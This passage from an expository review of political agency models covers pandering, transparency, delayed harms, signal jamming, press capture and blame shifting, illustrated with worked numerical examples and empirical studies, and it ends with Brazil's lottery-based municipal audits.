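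q > b/B

This is the familiar condition for discipline, with q in place of D. For the governor who values re-election at 100 and a temptation at 30, q must exceed 0.3. If q is between 0.3 and 0.35, he might still pander if voters expect him to, but above 0.35 he always makes the right decision in his first term. With 70 percent of officials congruent, voters then get 1.7 from a politician, more than the 1.4 they get from a judge. When q is below 0.3, either everyone panders or only some dissonant politicians do. The second outcome helps voters, because those politicians would otherwise have taken the wrong action.

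Independent evaluators can raise q. Maskin and Tirole suggest that bodies such as the US General Accounting Office play this role, and that they are usually unelected because elected evaluators might pander too.

Andrea Prat distinguished in 2005 between seeing what an agent does and seeing the consequences. In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters who see the decision but not how it turned out can reward only popularity. If they learned of the decision only once its result was known, a politician would gain nothing by choosing a popular action that he knew to be wrong. With q at 0.2, the governor would then follow his own preference, as a judge would, and be right 70 percent of the time. Pandering would make him right 60 percent of the time in the first row of the table and 80 percent in the second. Keeping the decision secret therefore helps only if officials are more likely to be right than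 the public. It also prevents voters from using the decision to identify dissonant politicians who care more about policy than office.

Good politicians may also pander to look honest, which in the model by Lodato and colleagues means avoiding policies that special interests favour. Bureaucrats who can overrule them weaken this motive, partly by making re-election less valuable to a politician who cares about policy. Suppose that a wrong policy costs 1, that good politicians and bad ones are equally common, that special interests happen to be right half the time, and that the future counts as much as the present. The formula of Lodato and colleagues then implies that a good politician panders if the private value of another term is at least

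1 − 0.25(1 − λ)

where λ is the chance that the bureaucrat wins a disagreement. If another term is worth 0.8 to him, he panders when bureaucrats are powerless but stops once λ exceeds 0.2. If it is worth more than 1, no amount of bureaucratic influence will stop him. Honest bureaucrats do not always oppose pandering either. They go along with it when the mistake costs little now and they fear a much costlier one under a bad successor.

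### When voters can see how hard a politician works

In the career-concerns model, an incumbent has no reason to work if voters can see his effort, because they will no longer mistake idleness for lack of ability. When ability and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, his effort is 0.28 if it is hidden, 0.14 if voters have an even chance of seeing it, and zero if they always see it. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita prove more generally that voters are better off not seeing effort unless effort and ability are substitutes.

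Yet voters in Ferejohn's model would gain from seeing effort, because they consider all politicians equally good and so lose nothing by rewarding it. Voters in career-concerns models want the abler candidate, and the effort they observe is not evidence of ability.

In *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, Blumenthal and Nunnari (2024) study voters who want an able politician but also like to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment. These voters consider a certain level of effort fair. If holding office is worth 1, each unit of effort above that level makes up for η units of missing ability, and each unit below it counts against the incumbent by the same amount.

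Suppose voters consider an effort of 0.28 fair, which is what the incumbent would supply if they could not see how much he did. If η, the weight they put on fairness, is 0.25, making effort visible cuts it to 0.14. If η is 0.5, effort stays at 0.28, and if η is 1, it rises to 0.53. Transparency therefore increases effort only when voters care enough about fairness, and they then choose slightly worse politicians. When η is 1, incumbents win 64 percent of the time, including some less able than the average challenger, and the average ability of winners falls from 0.28 to 0.27.

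Whether real voters care this much is unclear. Blumenthal and Nunnari report that, among about 1,900 Italians surveyed around the 2018 election, people more willing to punish unfairness were more likely to support populist parties and to think the euro was bad for Italy. The survey links reciprocity to political opinions but does not measure how much competence voters would give up to reward a hard-working politician.

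### Which kinds of information help

The table uses the career-concerns example to compare kinds of information. Voters always see the result, and they care only about ability when they choose. Ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 1.

| What else voters learn before the election | Effort in the first term | Average ability of the winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
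| How hard the incumbent worked | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| How able he is | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| How much of the result was luck | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Information about the consequences of politicians' actions is the kind least likely to make government worse. It helps if it arrives before the vote and lets voters separate the incumbent's part from luck. The exceptions found so far require special conditions, such as extremists whose positions are far from the voters' or effort that erases the differences between politicians.

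Information about politicians' character helps voters choose between them, but it can weaken voters' ability to discipline incumbents. If voters already know how able an incumbent is, his record cannot change their minds, so he has no reason to improve it.

Information about a politician's conduct helps when voters know which conduct they want, will vote on it, and can reward him enough to make him comply fully. If they don't know which conduct is right, he may pander. If they treat conduct only as a clue to ability, he may stop working. If the reward is too small to make him comply fully, he may abandon a compromise and defy them openly, which leaves them worse off. Revealing that a governor gave his friend an overpriced bridge contract avoids most of these dangers, because voters know the contract was wrong and there was no useful compromise to lose. Revealing his choice between two flood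 defences is riskier if voters won't learn which one works until after the election.

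## Harms that appear slowly or after the election

A flood defence may not face a serious flood until long after the governor who built it has stood for re-election, so voters at that election cannot judge him by how well it works. Retrospective voting can also fail when results appear before the election, if a harm grows so slowly that noise hides what any one term adds to it. By the time the total harm is obvious, several governments may have contributed.

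### Results that arrive after the vote

Suppose the governor can build the flood defence or not, and voters see nothing before the election that depends on his choice. Whatever voting rule they use, his chance of winning is the same either way:

Pr(re-elect | build) − Pr(re-elect | do not build) = 0

D is therefore zero, so he has no electoral reason to build, however much he values re-election. Usually he has a reason not to, because voters notice the cost. Suppose voters expect him not to build and would re-elect him half the time if he doesn't. If building makes this term's results worse by 0.2σ, his chance of winning drops from 50 to 42 percent.

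Policies on climate change, population ageing and public debt can make people worse off for years before they help. *On the optimality of policy choices* calls this the "down-up problem". If voters hold biased beliefs about such policies, retrospective voting gives politicians a further reason to choose badly.

But voters do not have to be biased for politicians to neglect the future. Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, add investment to the career-concerns model:

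result this term = ability + effort − investment + noise

result next term = ability + f(investment) + noise

Here f is the return on investment, which rises more slowly as investment grows. Voters see only this term's result before they vote. The incumbent cares about citizens' welfare as well as his job. If he values the future as much as the present, he invests an amount i such that

f′(i) = 1 + Bφ(0)/√(σ²ability + σ²noise)

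The best level of investment for voters is where f′(i) = 1, so that the last unit invested returns exactly one unit. The extra term is the electoral penalty for investing, since each unit invested lowers the current result by one unit.

The table applies the model with B = 5, σability = 1 and f(i) = 2√i, which makes the ideal investment 1. The figures are illustrative.

| σnoise | Investment | Effort | Average ability of the winner |
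|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 2.99 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.63 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.04 |

As with effort, voters expect the incumbent to underinvest and allow for it when judging him, so underinvesting does not help him win. But investing more would risk his re-election, because voters would mistake the lower short-term result for a lack of ability.

Noise makes the incumbent invest more because the current result then affects his chance of winning less. Voters are still worse off in this example, since they lose more from lower effort and poorer selection than they gain from investment. Over both terms, their welfare falls from 3.95 without noise to 2.21 when σnoise is 10. A one-term limit would raise investment to its ideal level, but voters' welfare would be only 2.00, because politicians would lose the electoral incentive to work and voters would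 lose the chance to keep able ones. Without noise, the limit would help voters only if effort had almost no effect, with each unit raising the result by less than about 0.15.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia also report that in 20 OECD countries between 1975 and 2000, deficits tended to shrink after economic volatility. The deficit fell by about 0.35 percent of GDP after a one-point rise in their measure of volatility. This fits the model, but they describe the evidence as preliminary, and volatility may lead governments to cut deficits for reasons unrelated to elections.

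### Longer terms and lasting parties

A longer term helps if it lets the result arrive before the vote. If a policy takes six years to work, a governor with a four-year term gets no credit for it, but one with an eight-year term does if he starts it within his first two years. But a longer term also weakens the threat of removal. In the example from Barro's model, the incumbent would keep 32 percent of what he could have taken, up from 18 percent.

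Even when terms are long, the effects of policies that a governor starts late in the term don't appear until after the election. Bonfiglioli and Gancia therefore expect governments to adopt more long-term policies early in their terms, and they cite evidence that new governments are more inclined to fiscal discipline. However, *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (2024), which followed politicians for three years, found no evidence that their policy choices depended on how close the next election was.

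Voters would also have to remember results for longer. According to *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?*, the effect of economic performance on votes halves after about a year and a half and approaches zero after five years. At that rate, results from three years before an election count a quarter as much as those just before it, and results from seven years before count 4 percent as much. The same study finds that growth over the previous five years still affects votes, because growth adds up over a longer period.

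Other evidence suggests that voters are less forgetful. *More Misinformed than Myopic* (2014) reports that voters in a presidential election were no more accurate about the recent economy than about the longer record. Thinking about the short term rather than the long term had no consistent effect on whether they held the incumbent responsible.

*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that mayors gained votes from a disaster almost only when it struck in the three months before an election. The study suggests that voters may not reward investment in preparedness, though this is an inference from when mayors gain votes. It fits the case of the flood defence, which is seen to be useful only when a flood comes.

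A party can outlast the governor and benefit from his investment at a later election. Suppose the defence proves its worth one term after the vote, and the result then raises the chance of winning by 38 percentage points. If voters credit only the party in office, the governor's party must first win the coming election. With an even chance of that, a discount factor of 0.9 and re-election worth 100, the investment is worth

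0.9 × 0.5 × 0.38 × 100 ≈ 17

A result that arrived before the coming vote would have been worth 38. The investment would be worth 34 if voters credited the party even when it was in opposition, but they would have to remember who built the defence.

*An experimental investigation of voter myopia in economic evaluations* found that Turkish voters could judge a long-serving government on its whole record, and that this judgment affected their votes more than recent performance did. A single party had governed throughout, so voters did not have to trace results back to an earlier government.

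Delay does not always remove governments' incentive to invest. Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova conclude in *Policy Myopia* that voters' inability to see some investments immediately is not enough by itself to bias policy towards the short term. In their theory, rational voters set standards that permit this bias when electoral control is imperfect or governments cannot commit tax revenue in advance. Aidt and Dutta (2007), in *Policy myopia and economic growth*, describe the outcome as second best, meaning the best that voters can get under those constraints.

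### Early signs of later results

Voters could also reward a policy before it works if they can already see something that predicts its later results. Suppose engineers estimate future flood damage before the election. If building a flood defence lowers their estimate by 1, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2, then D, the increase in the governor's chance of re-election, is about 0.20. A governor who values re-election at 100 would give up as much as 20 to build the defence.

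The indicator has to tell voters something they do not think they already know. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a noisy report on how much the incumbent invested would have no effect, because voters already expect a certain amount and attribute any difference to error in the report. They respond only if they have some chance of seeing the true amount. A 50% chance of seeing it would halve the electoral penalty for investing, but it would also halve the electoral incentive to work.

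Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, question whether public investment is as invisible as theorists often assume. Voters can see a new bridge or park as soon as construction begins, and the work may create local jobs. In an influential 1990 model by Kenneth Rogoff, by contrast, investment produces nothing visible until after the next election, so governments favour current spending. Researchers found this pattern in Portuguese municipalities, which cut investment in favour of more visible spending when they faced an uncertain election.

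Cronert and Nyman invited Swedish local councillors to take a survey, and 3,925 of them (32 percent) replied. Most thought that electoral competition encouraged investment, and municipalities did invest more in years when competition was strong. The councillors were less willing to support an investment that required a loss, such as a tax rise or spending cut, than one they could pay for from a surplus.

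Sweden is a favourable case for finding higher investment before elections, because its municipalities can borrow to invest but not to cover current spending. Investment is therefore one of the few ways they can increase spending at that time. Voters can see from construction that a project has started, but this is weaker evidence that it will be useful, so a governor who wants credit for starting projects has as much reason to start a bad bridge as a good one.

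Some governments invest without expecting any credit. Cronert and Nyman note that an incumbent who is likely to lose may invest in infrastructure or sustainable energy to limit what his successor can do. This motive is strongest when the prospect of re-election gives him the least reason to invest.

### Models in which effort pays off at once

Political agency models often leave out delayed effects by assuming that a politician's effort has only short-term effects. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, call this assumption standard and relax it in a model where voters hold a fixed, mistaken belief about a politician's ability and a body such as Congress examines his results.

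Suppose voters think a president from the other party is one unit less able than he is. His results are better than they expected, so they attribute the extra unit to effort. If effort has no lasting value, they dismiss it as manipulation for electoral gain and under-reward him by one unit. If half its value lasts, they give him credit for that half and under-reward him by half a unit. If all of it lasts, they reward him correctly, although they still mistake his ability for effort.

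Echenique and Li say that the bias may reverse when effort has lasting effects, but their formula implies only that it shrinks, at least when voters' beliefs fit the average results they see. Lasting benefits do not directly make the president work harder, since his effort depends on how closely Congress examines his results. The model does not cover a policy whose benefits are entirely invisible before the vote, because it assumes that effort improves current as well as future results.

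### A loss of one-tenth of σ per term

Some harms, such as the loss of soil fertility, groundwater or human control over AI systems, appear before the vote but only a little at a time. Suppose bad conduct permanently lowers voters' welfare by 0.1σ each term, while good conduct prevents the loss. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is independent from one term to the next.

With Δ = 0.1σ, the formula for D gives

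D = 2Φ(0.05) − 1 ≈ 0.04

The incumbent behaves well only if 0.04B is at least b, where B is the value of re-election and b is the value of the temptation. Re-election must therefore be worth at least about 25 times as much as the temptation. A governor who values re-election at 100 gives in to any temptation worth more than 4.

This assumes that voters know exactly how well off they were when the term began. If they instead compare two noisy readings, the noise in the difference is √2σ. D then drops to about 0.028, and re-election must be worth about 35 times the temptation.

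Voters would also be bad at choosing between politicians, even if something else kept incumbents working. In Li and Hu's model, an electorate's selection power is at most half its incentive power, so an electorate with an incentive power of 0.04 would have a selection power of at most 0.02.

Evidence of the decline does build up over time. After n terms of bad conduct, welfare is 0.1nσ below its starting level on average. A single reading is therefore expected to be 2σ below a known baseline after

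2σ / 0.1σ = 20 terms

With four-year terms, this takes 80 years. Noise alone would produce such a low reading only about 2 percent of the time.

Voters could instead fit a straight line to the whole record. With one reading per term, the standard error of the slope is

σ√(12 / [n(n² − 1)])

A decline of 0.1σ per term is at least twice this error once n(n² − 1) reaches 4,800, which takes about 17 terms, or 68 years. Fitting a line saves little time because voters have to estimate the starting level as well as the slope. If they knew the starting level and made the line pass through it, they would need about 11 terms.

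Even after these periods, voters would miss the decline about half the time by chance, because the decline they observe would only average 2σ or two standard errors. They would need even longer if the noise persisted from one term to the next, because a slow natural cycle can look like a trend.

### One loss, many governments

Once voters know that welfare has fallen by 2σ over 20 terms, they still have to decide what to do about the current government, which caused at most one-twentieth of the loss.

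Suppose voters keep the standard K that was right at the start, 0.05σ below the original baseline. The twentieth government inherits a level 1.9σ below that baseline. It meets the standard 3.2 percent of the time if it behaves well and 2.6 percent if it behaves badly. Voters are angry about a real loss, but they punish good and bad governments almost equally. Because good conduct improves a government's chances by less than one percentage point, re-election would have to be worth about 150 times the temptation in order to deter bad conduct.

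Voters do better if they lower K to match what each government inherits, which returns D to 0.04. But they then treat every earlier loss as normal, and each past government has already avoided punishment for its small share of those losses.

A lasting party is easier to blame than ten separate governments, but voters would still need a better measurement to tell the harm from noise. If one party governed for ten terms and voters judged it only at the end, bad conduct throughout would lower the final reading by 1σ, which raises D to 0.38. However, the party would have gained from giving in to temptation ten times. Ignoring discounting, re-election would have to be worth about 26 times the gain from each temptation to deter this, almost the same as before. If voters used all ten readings and knew the baseline, the figure would fall to about 15.

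### When one task reveals more about ability

Governments can also neglect slow harms because they have other work that voters can judge more easily. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in firms in 1991. Workers neglect the rest of their job if their employer rewards them for the part that is easy to measure. In a 2012 review, Scott Ashworth applies the idea to an incumbent who divides his effort between promoting short-run economic growth and limiting global warming.

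Suppose the same ability helps with both tasks:

growth result = growth effort + ability + growth noise

climate result = climate effort + ability + climate noise

Ability and growth noise each have a standard deviation of 1, but climate noise has a standard deviation of 10. Voters want the more able politician, so they weight each result by the inverse of its noise variance. Climate noise has 100 times the variance of growth noise, so they give growth 100 times as much weight as climate.

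The incumbent's disutility from work depends on his total effort, so he puts all of it into growth, where it most improves his chance of re-election. If B = 1 and the disutility is half the square of total effort, he supplies 0.28 units of effort to growth and none to climate.

Suppose voters care 20 times as much about climate as about growth. They should still vote mainly on growth, because it is the better guide to which politician is abler, and the abler politician will do better at both tasks next term. Even voters who care only about climate therefore have a reason to vote on growth. The winner's average ability is 0.28 if voters use both results, but 0.04 if they use only the climate result. Voting only on the climate result also leads the incumbent to put only 0.04 units of effort into climate.

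Voters in this example give full weight to future harm and choose the politician most likely to reduce it. The incumbent still neglects the climate because work on it does little to show that he is competent.

The conclusion is less extreme if the two tasks need different abilities. Growth then gives voters no information about how well a politician would handle the climate. Voters weight each task by its importance times the share of the variation in its result that comes from ability, leaving effort aside. Growth gets a weight of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and climate gets 20 × 1/101 ≈ 0.2. The incumbent still works only on growth, and he would switch to climate only if voters cared about it more than roughly 50 times as much as growth.

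A more accurate measure of each government's effect on the climate would reduce the distortion. Another option is to make different officials responsible for growth and the climate, so that no official can neglect the climate to improve his record on growth. The climate official could be unelected, like Maskin and Tirole's judge, but he would then have no electoral reason to work on the climate.

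*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) offers a rival explanation that does depend on biased voters. In its model, thinking about their future welfare makes people feel better or worse now, so they have a reason to play down bad news. They cannot turn a warning into good news, but they can treat it as less informative than it is. Politicians who want to win then have less reason to offer efficient climate policies. Better measurement would help less under this explanation than under Ashworth's, because voters could discount the new evidence too.

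## Signals that politicians and others can manipulate

A governor who knows which figure voters watch can try to change the figure, what voters hear about it, or whom they hold responsible for it. *Signal jamming* means spending effort or resources to raise the signal and look better, whether or not this helps voters. It can waste those resources even when it deceives no one.

### Inflation that fools nobody

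Take again the governor who puts the jobless on a temporary payroll before an election. Leaving real work aside, voters see

published result = ability + inflation + noise

This is the career-concerns model, except that the politician inflates the result instead of exerting effort. With the same numbers as in that model, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, he inflates the result by 0.28. Voters expect this and subtract 0.28, so they choose between the candidates as well as they would if he hadn't inflated it.

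As with effort, the governor can't stop inflating the figure without hurting his chance of re-election, which would fall from 50 to 42 percent if he published an honest one. He inflates it by 0.28 units, and the average winner is abler than the average candidate by the same amount. If each unit of inflation costs taxpayers one unit, the waste cancels everything they gain by keeping able governors.

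Better measurement makes this waste worse. Without noise, he would inflate the result by 0.40, because each bit of inflation would improve his chances more. A precise figure gives him more reason to do whatever raises it, so its value to voters depends on whether real work or manipulation raises it more easily. Suppose his disutility depends on his total effort, and an hour spent on the payroll scheme improves the figure by 20 percent more than an hour of real work. He then does no real work, and voters get nothing from him even if they understand this perfectly.

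Voters can correct for inflated figures only if they know how much each governor inflates them. Suppose some governors have friends in the statistics office and others do not, so that the amount they inflate varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 3, independently of ability. These differences act like noise to voters, although politicians cause them. The average ability of winners drops from 0.28 to 0.12. The average winner also inflates the figures by 1.08 more than the average candidate would, so the election now selects mainly for skill at manipulation.

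If every governor inflates the signal equally and voters, suspecting nothing, don't correct for it, a governor wins 58 percent of the time, but the average ability of winners falls only from 0.282 to 0.277. In this example, selection suffers much more when voters don't know who manipulates more than when they don't know that anyone manipulates at all.

### Campaigning that reveals ability

Voters may reward an activity they consider useless if able politicians are better at it. Daley and Snowberg (2011), in *Even if it's not Bribery*, model candidates who divide their effort between making policy and raising campaign money from donors who get no favours in return. If those better at making policy are also better at fundraising, they will raise and spend money even when voters care only about legislation.

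A simplified example shows why. Suppose being thought able is worth 60 to a candidate, and the efforts needed are as follows.

| | Able candidate | Less able candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing one good law | 15 | 20 |
| Raising $1 million | 10 | 20 |

An able candidate has to do enough that imitating him would cost a rival at least 60. Either three laws or $3 million would be enough. The laws would cost him 45 and the money only 30, so he raises the money. Voters correctly conclude that he is able and vote for him.

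Voters would prefer to promise their votes to whoever passed the most laws. But they would not keep that promise, because by election day the laws are in the past and voters want the abler candidate, whom they can already identify from his fundraising. *A Multi-Dimensional Signaling Model of Campaign Finance*, the working version of the article, attributes the problem to voters' inability to reward or punish past policy. The voters in Fearon's model could not carry out a threat for the same reason.

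If the law banned fundraising, the able candidate would pass three laws instead. Voters would get the laws and still learn who was able, while he would be 15 worse off. Daley and Snowberg likewise conclude that campaign finance reform helps voters but hurts politicians, and they expect successful politicians to oppose it. Their argument depends on fundraising and policymaking drawing on similar abilities. If a candidate's money comes mostly from rich friends, voters learn little from it about how well he will govern.

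*How the money chase governs our elections* (Grossmann 2025), an interview with the political scientist Danielle Thomsen, reports that the top fundraiser wins 92 percent of the time in US congressional primaries and general elections. Donors like to back likely winners, so this figure does not measure how much money helps candidates win. Candidates spend almost as much on raising money as they collect, and the money is valuable mostly as a signal. They also aim some of the signalling at rivals, who may drop out when they see a large total.

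*Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (2026) argues that if voters receive more precise signals about politicians' cultural views than about their economic views, politicians use campaign rhetoric to signal more about culture, even when the economy matters more to voters. This resembles the case of the incumbent who neglected the climate because growth was a better guide to his ability.

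### Paying the press to stay silent

Some politicians hide bad results instead of producing good-looking ones. Besley and Prat model an incumbent who can pay news outlets to suppress a story. In the basic version of their model, the incumbent is either good or bad by nature, and before the election voters do not see how well he has served them.

1. If the incumbent is bad, all n outlets obtain proof of it with probability q. If he is good, there is nothing to find. Outlets cannot invent stories.
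2. He knows what they have found and privately offers each outlet a payment for its silence.
3. Each outlet accepts or publishes. Those that publish divide an audience worth v equally between them.
4. Voters learn the truth if even one outlet publishes. They then vote.

The payment need not be cash. For example, a newspaper owner who also makes cars may benefit from a limit on car imports. Let t be the incumbent's cost of giving an outlet one unit of benefit. This cost is low if the state owns the outlet, and high if the law makes favours difficult or risky.

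Suppose re-election is worth 100 to a governor, an outlet that publishes a story alone earns v = 10, and each 1 an outlet receives from the governor costs him t = 1.8. To silence six outlets, he has to give each one the full 10, because an outlet that expects the other five to stay silent can earn that much by publishing. Replacing only the 10/6 that each would earn if all six published would cost him 18 in total, but it would not keep them silent. Silencing all six would cost 6 × 1.8 × 10 = 108, which is more than re-election is worth, so he pays none of them and the story appears. If there were only five outlets, the cost would be 90, and he would buy them all.

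In general, he can capture the press if

n × t × v ≤ B

where B is the value of re-election. A merger that reduces six independent outlets to five would therefore end critical coverage completely in this example. A more valuable office makes capture easier, because the incumbent can afford to pay more for silence.

Voters should read silence differently depending on whether the incumbent has captured the press. Suppose half of incumbents are good and a free press exposes 60 percent of bad ones (q = 0.6). If the press is free and reports no scandal, the chance that the incumbent is good rises from 50 to 71 percent. If he has captured the press, voters would hear nothing in any case, so the chance stays at 50 percent. Voters understand this, but it does not help them find out what happened. Since the challenger is no better on average, Besley and Prat assume that voters keep the incumbent.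 With a free press, voters would have a good politician in the second term 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under capture.

Besley and Prat also consider outlets that choose how much to spend on investigation. The governor who can afford to silence five outlets then loses office only if the sixth-best newsroom also finds the evidence. The best five spend the most, partly because the governor will pay a lot to suppress a story that only one outlet has. The sixth has less reason to investigate, because it earns money only when the evidence is so easy to find that the others have it too. A country can therefore have excellent investigative journalists whose most damaging discoveries never reach voters.

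Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of the bribes he paid. Those to the media were about a hundred times as large as those to judges and politicians. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, whom Besley and Prat cite, concluded that the media had been the strongest check on the government.

Besley and Prat also compare 88 countries. Chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. They had also served about twice as long where a few newspapers dominated the market. Corruption was higher in countries with either feature. Besley and Prat acknowledge that these comparisons do not show causation. A ruler who has escaped electoral control may then take over the newspapers.

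### Voters who learn from irrelevant events

A politician photographed eating at a cheap restaurant tells voters nothing about his ability if every politician does the same. Camargo, Karpuska and Lorecchio (2023), in *Political Accountability and Misinformation*, study how an incumbent's effort changes when some voters think such events are informative. In their model, the incumbent does not know his own ability and wants as large a share of the vote as possible. His success in providing a public good depends on his ability and effort, and everyone sees whether he succeeds. Everyone also sees an irrelevant event, which "misguided" voters use to judge his ability.

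Suppose that able and less able incumbents are equally common and that, at the effort voters expect, able ones succeed 60 percent of the time and less able ones 40 percent. Voters who ignore the photograph put the chance that the incumbent is able at 60 percent after a success and 40 percent after a failure. If they have no other reason to prefer either candidate, they all vote for the incumbent after a success and against him after a failure.

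Now suppose 40 percent of voters are misguided, and the photograph moves their estimate of the chance that he is able to either 70 or 30 percent, with equal probability. If they liked the photograph, they still put that chance at 61 percent after a failure, and if they disliked it, they put it at only 39 percent after a success, so the photograph alone decides their votes. A success now raises his expected vote share from 20 to 80 percent, instead of from 0 to 100, so he gains 40 percent less from improving his chance of success.

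Camargo and colleagues prove that when voters' preferences are this similar, misguided voters cannot raise the incumbent's effort and may lower it. A less persuasive photograph that moved misguided voters' estimates only to 55 or 45 percent would do no harm, because the incumbent's actual record would still decide every vote.

Misguided voters can make an incumbent work harder when voters' preferences differ more. Suppose 40 percent of the electorate are supporters who would just barely keep the incumbent after a failure, while everyone else would remove him. If no voters are misguided, he gets 40 percent of the vote after a failure and 100 percent after a success. If all voters are misguided, an unflattering photograph turns his supporters against him after a failure. When half of photographs are unflattering, his expected share after a failure drops to 20 percent. Success then gains him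 80 points instead of 60, so he works harder.

This happens only if the supporters are close to changing their minds and a flattering photograph does not sway enough opponents to offset the effect. Camargo and colleagues chose the preferences in their example to produce this result, so the example shows that irrelevant information can help but gives no reason to think it usually does.

### Blaming someone else

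Politicians do not have to change or hide a bad result if they can persuade voters that someone else caused it. In the unemployment example, the governor's chance of re-election was 70 percent after good conduct and 35 percent after bad. Suppose that when unemployment does not fall, he can still win one time in five by blaming the legislature. His chances rise to 76 and 48 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 28. Honesty is now worth 28 to him and his friend's contract is worth 30, so he accepts the contract.

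Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2026), in *Blameocracy*, study how often members of the US Congress make such claims and whether they benefit. They trained a language model on 3,958 hand-labelled tweets and used it to classify 4.2 million tweets from 2012 to 2023. A tweet counts as blame if it links a political actor to a bad outcome and as credit if it links one to a good outcome. Sixteen percent of the tweets assigned blame and 20 percent claimed credit. Their combined share rose from about a fifth of all tweets to nearly half over the period.

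Bilotta and colleagues estimated how blame and credit in politicians' tweets affected donations, using the fact that a festival in 2007 helped Twitter spread earlier in some counties than in others. They compared donations to the same politician in the same month between counties with more and less early exposure to Twitter. In a county with average Twitter use, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a politician's tweets that assigned blame raised revenue from small donations by about 2.6 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share that assigned credit raised it by about 0.5 percent. Blame also increased the number of donors, but credit did not. Ideologically extreme donors gave more after blame and less after credit, while moderate donors did the reverse.

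They also used 92,211 survey responses from before the 2020 House elections. Support for a representative rose by 1 percentage point in the week after a day on which all of the representative's tweets assigned blame, and the effect faded within two weeks. After days on which all the tweets claimed credit, support rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The survey therefore suggests that assigning blame raises support, but the two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to establish that it does so more than claiming credit. The donation results are stronger evidence of that difference.

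Negative tweets that did not link anyone to an outcome brought no similar gains, so the benefit does not seem to come from negativity alone. Tweets that assigned blame also averaged nearly four times as many retweets as other messages.

Bilotta and colleagues then had an AI model check 413,836 claims about the economy against standard macroeconomics. It rated only about 10 percent as correct without further qualification. It found that 44 percent of blame claims needed major qualifications, compared with 16 percent of credit claims. But fewer than 2 percent of either kind had no plausible support. These ratings depend on the model's judgment, and a claim that needs qualifying may still be partly right.

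The study does not measure whether blaming others weakens electoral discipline. If blame raises every incumbent's support by 1 point, the effort is wasted, but good conduct keeps the same advantage over bad. Blame weakens discipline if it helps incumbents most after bad results, as in the governor's case.

### Partisan blame without partisan bias

Voters can also assign blame along partisan lines without politicians encouraging them to. Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguous Attribution*, show that this can happen even when voters reason correctly, provided they are unsure who is responsible.

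Suppose party A runs the regional government and party B the central government, and a voter thinks each is equally likely to be responsible for hospitals. He gives A a 90 percent chance of being competent and B a 40 percent chance. Hospitals are bad 10 percent of the time under a competent government and 70 percent under an incompetent one. If he learns the hospitals are bad, he should conclude that B is 74 percent likely to be responsible, because he already thought B more likely to fail. His estimate that A is competent falls only from 90 to 81 percent. It would have fallen to 56 percent if he had known that A was in charge.

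A voter with the opposite opinion of the parties would see the same hospitals, apply the same rule of probability, and blame A just as confidently.

Alonso and colleagues tested this with an original survey on public healthcare. People who thought healthcare was good tended to credit the level of government run by their preferred party, and people who thought it was bad blamed the level run by the party they disliked. These patterns disappeared where one party ran both levels. Respondents who were told the official quality of healthcare changed their views in the partisan direction that the model predicts. Better information about results therefore did not settle which level of government was responsible for them.

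*An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, an article on blame during the COVID-19 pandemic, likewise finds stronger evidence that selective blame came from beliefs about presidential competence than from partisan wishful thinking. Voters may also disagree about the result. Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is to Blame (or Praise)?*, report evidence that biased judgments of service quality may matter more than biased judgments of responsibility. Clearer lines of responsibility would greatly help the voters Alonso and colleagues describe, but would do less for people who rate hospitals as good wherever their own party is in charge.

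### Which requirement each failure breaks

These failures break different requirements from the list at the start, so they need different remedies.

| Failure | Requirement it breaks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | The incumbent cannot raise the signal without raising welfare | A measure he cannot influence |
| Suppression | Results are visible before the vote | More independent outlets, and laws that make favours to them costly |
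| Misreading | Voters can separate the incumbent's part from chance | Voters who recognise irrelevant events |
| Shifted blame | Voters can separate the incumbent's part from what others did | A clear division of responsibility |

Misread signals and shifted blame also make it harder for voters to judge incumbents by the same standard. Two people can agree that a policy failed but disagree about whether the incumbent should lose, because one of them liked a photograph or thinks another government was responsible.

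A remedy for one failure can worsen another. If the law made the governor solely responsible for employment, he could no longer blame the legislature, but he would gain more from inflating the employment figure. More independent newspapers would make it harder for him to suppress the figure, but they could spread his accusations to more readers.

Small failures also add up. The governor in the unemployment example refuses his friend's contract only if voters respond properly to his record in at least six terms out of seven. Suppose three failures each occur independently in one term in twenty: he suppresses the figure, an irrelevant event decides the election, or he can escape blame for a bad result. Honesty is then worth almost exactly 30 to him, and any further manipulation would lead him to sign.

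## Tests with audits, information campaigns and laboratory elections

Measuring how much good conduct raises an incumbent's chance of re-election is hard, because voters usually hear about it from newspapers and rivals, who have their own reasons for speaking up. A clean test needs chance to decide which voters learn about conduct, as it did in a lottery that Brazil's federal government began holding in 2003.

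### Audits drawn by lottery

Each draw picked municipalities with fewer than 450,000 residents. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each one checking how the mayor had spent federal money, and the government published a summary of what they found. Chance determined whether an audit came out before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used this timing to compare 373 mayors eligible for a second term. They counted cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated prices. One municipality paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and the contractor gave the mayor an apartment.

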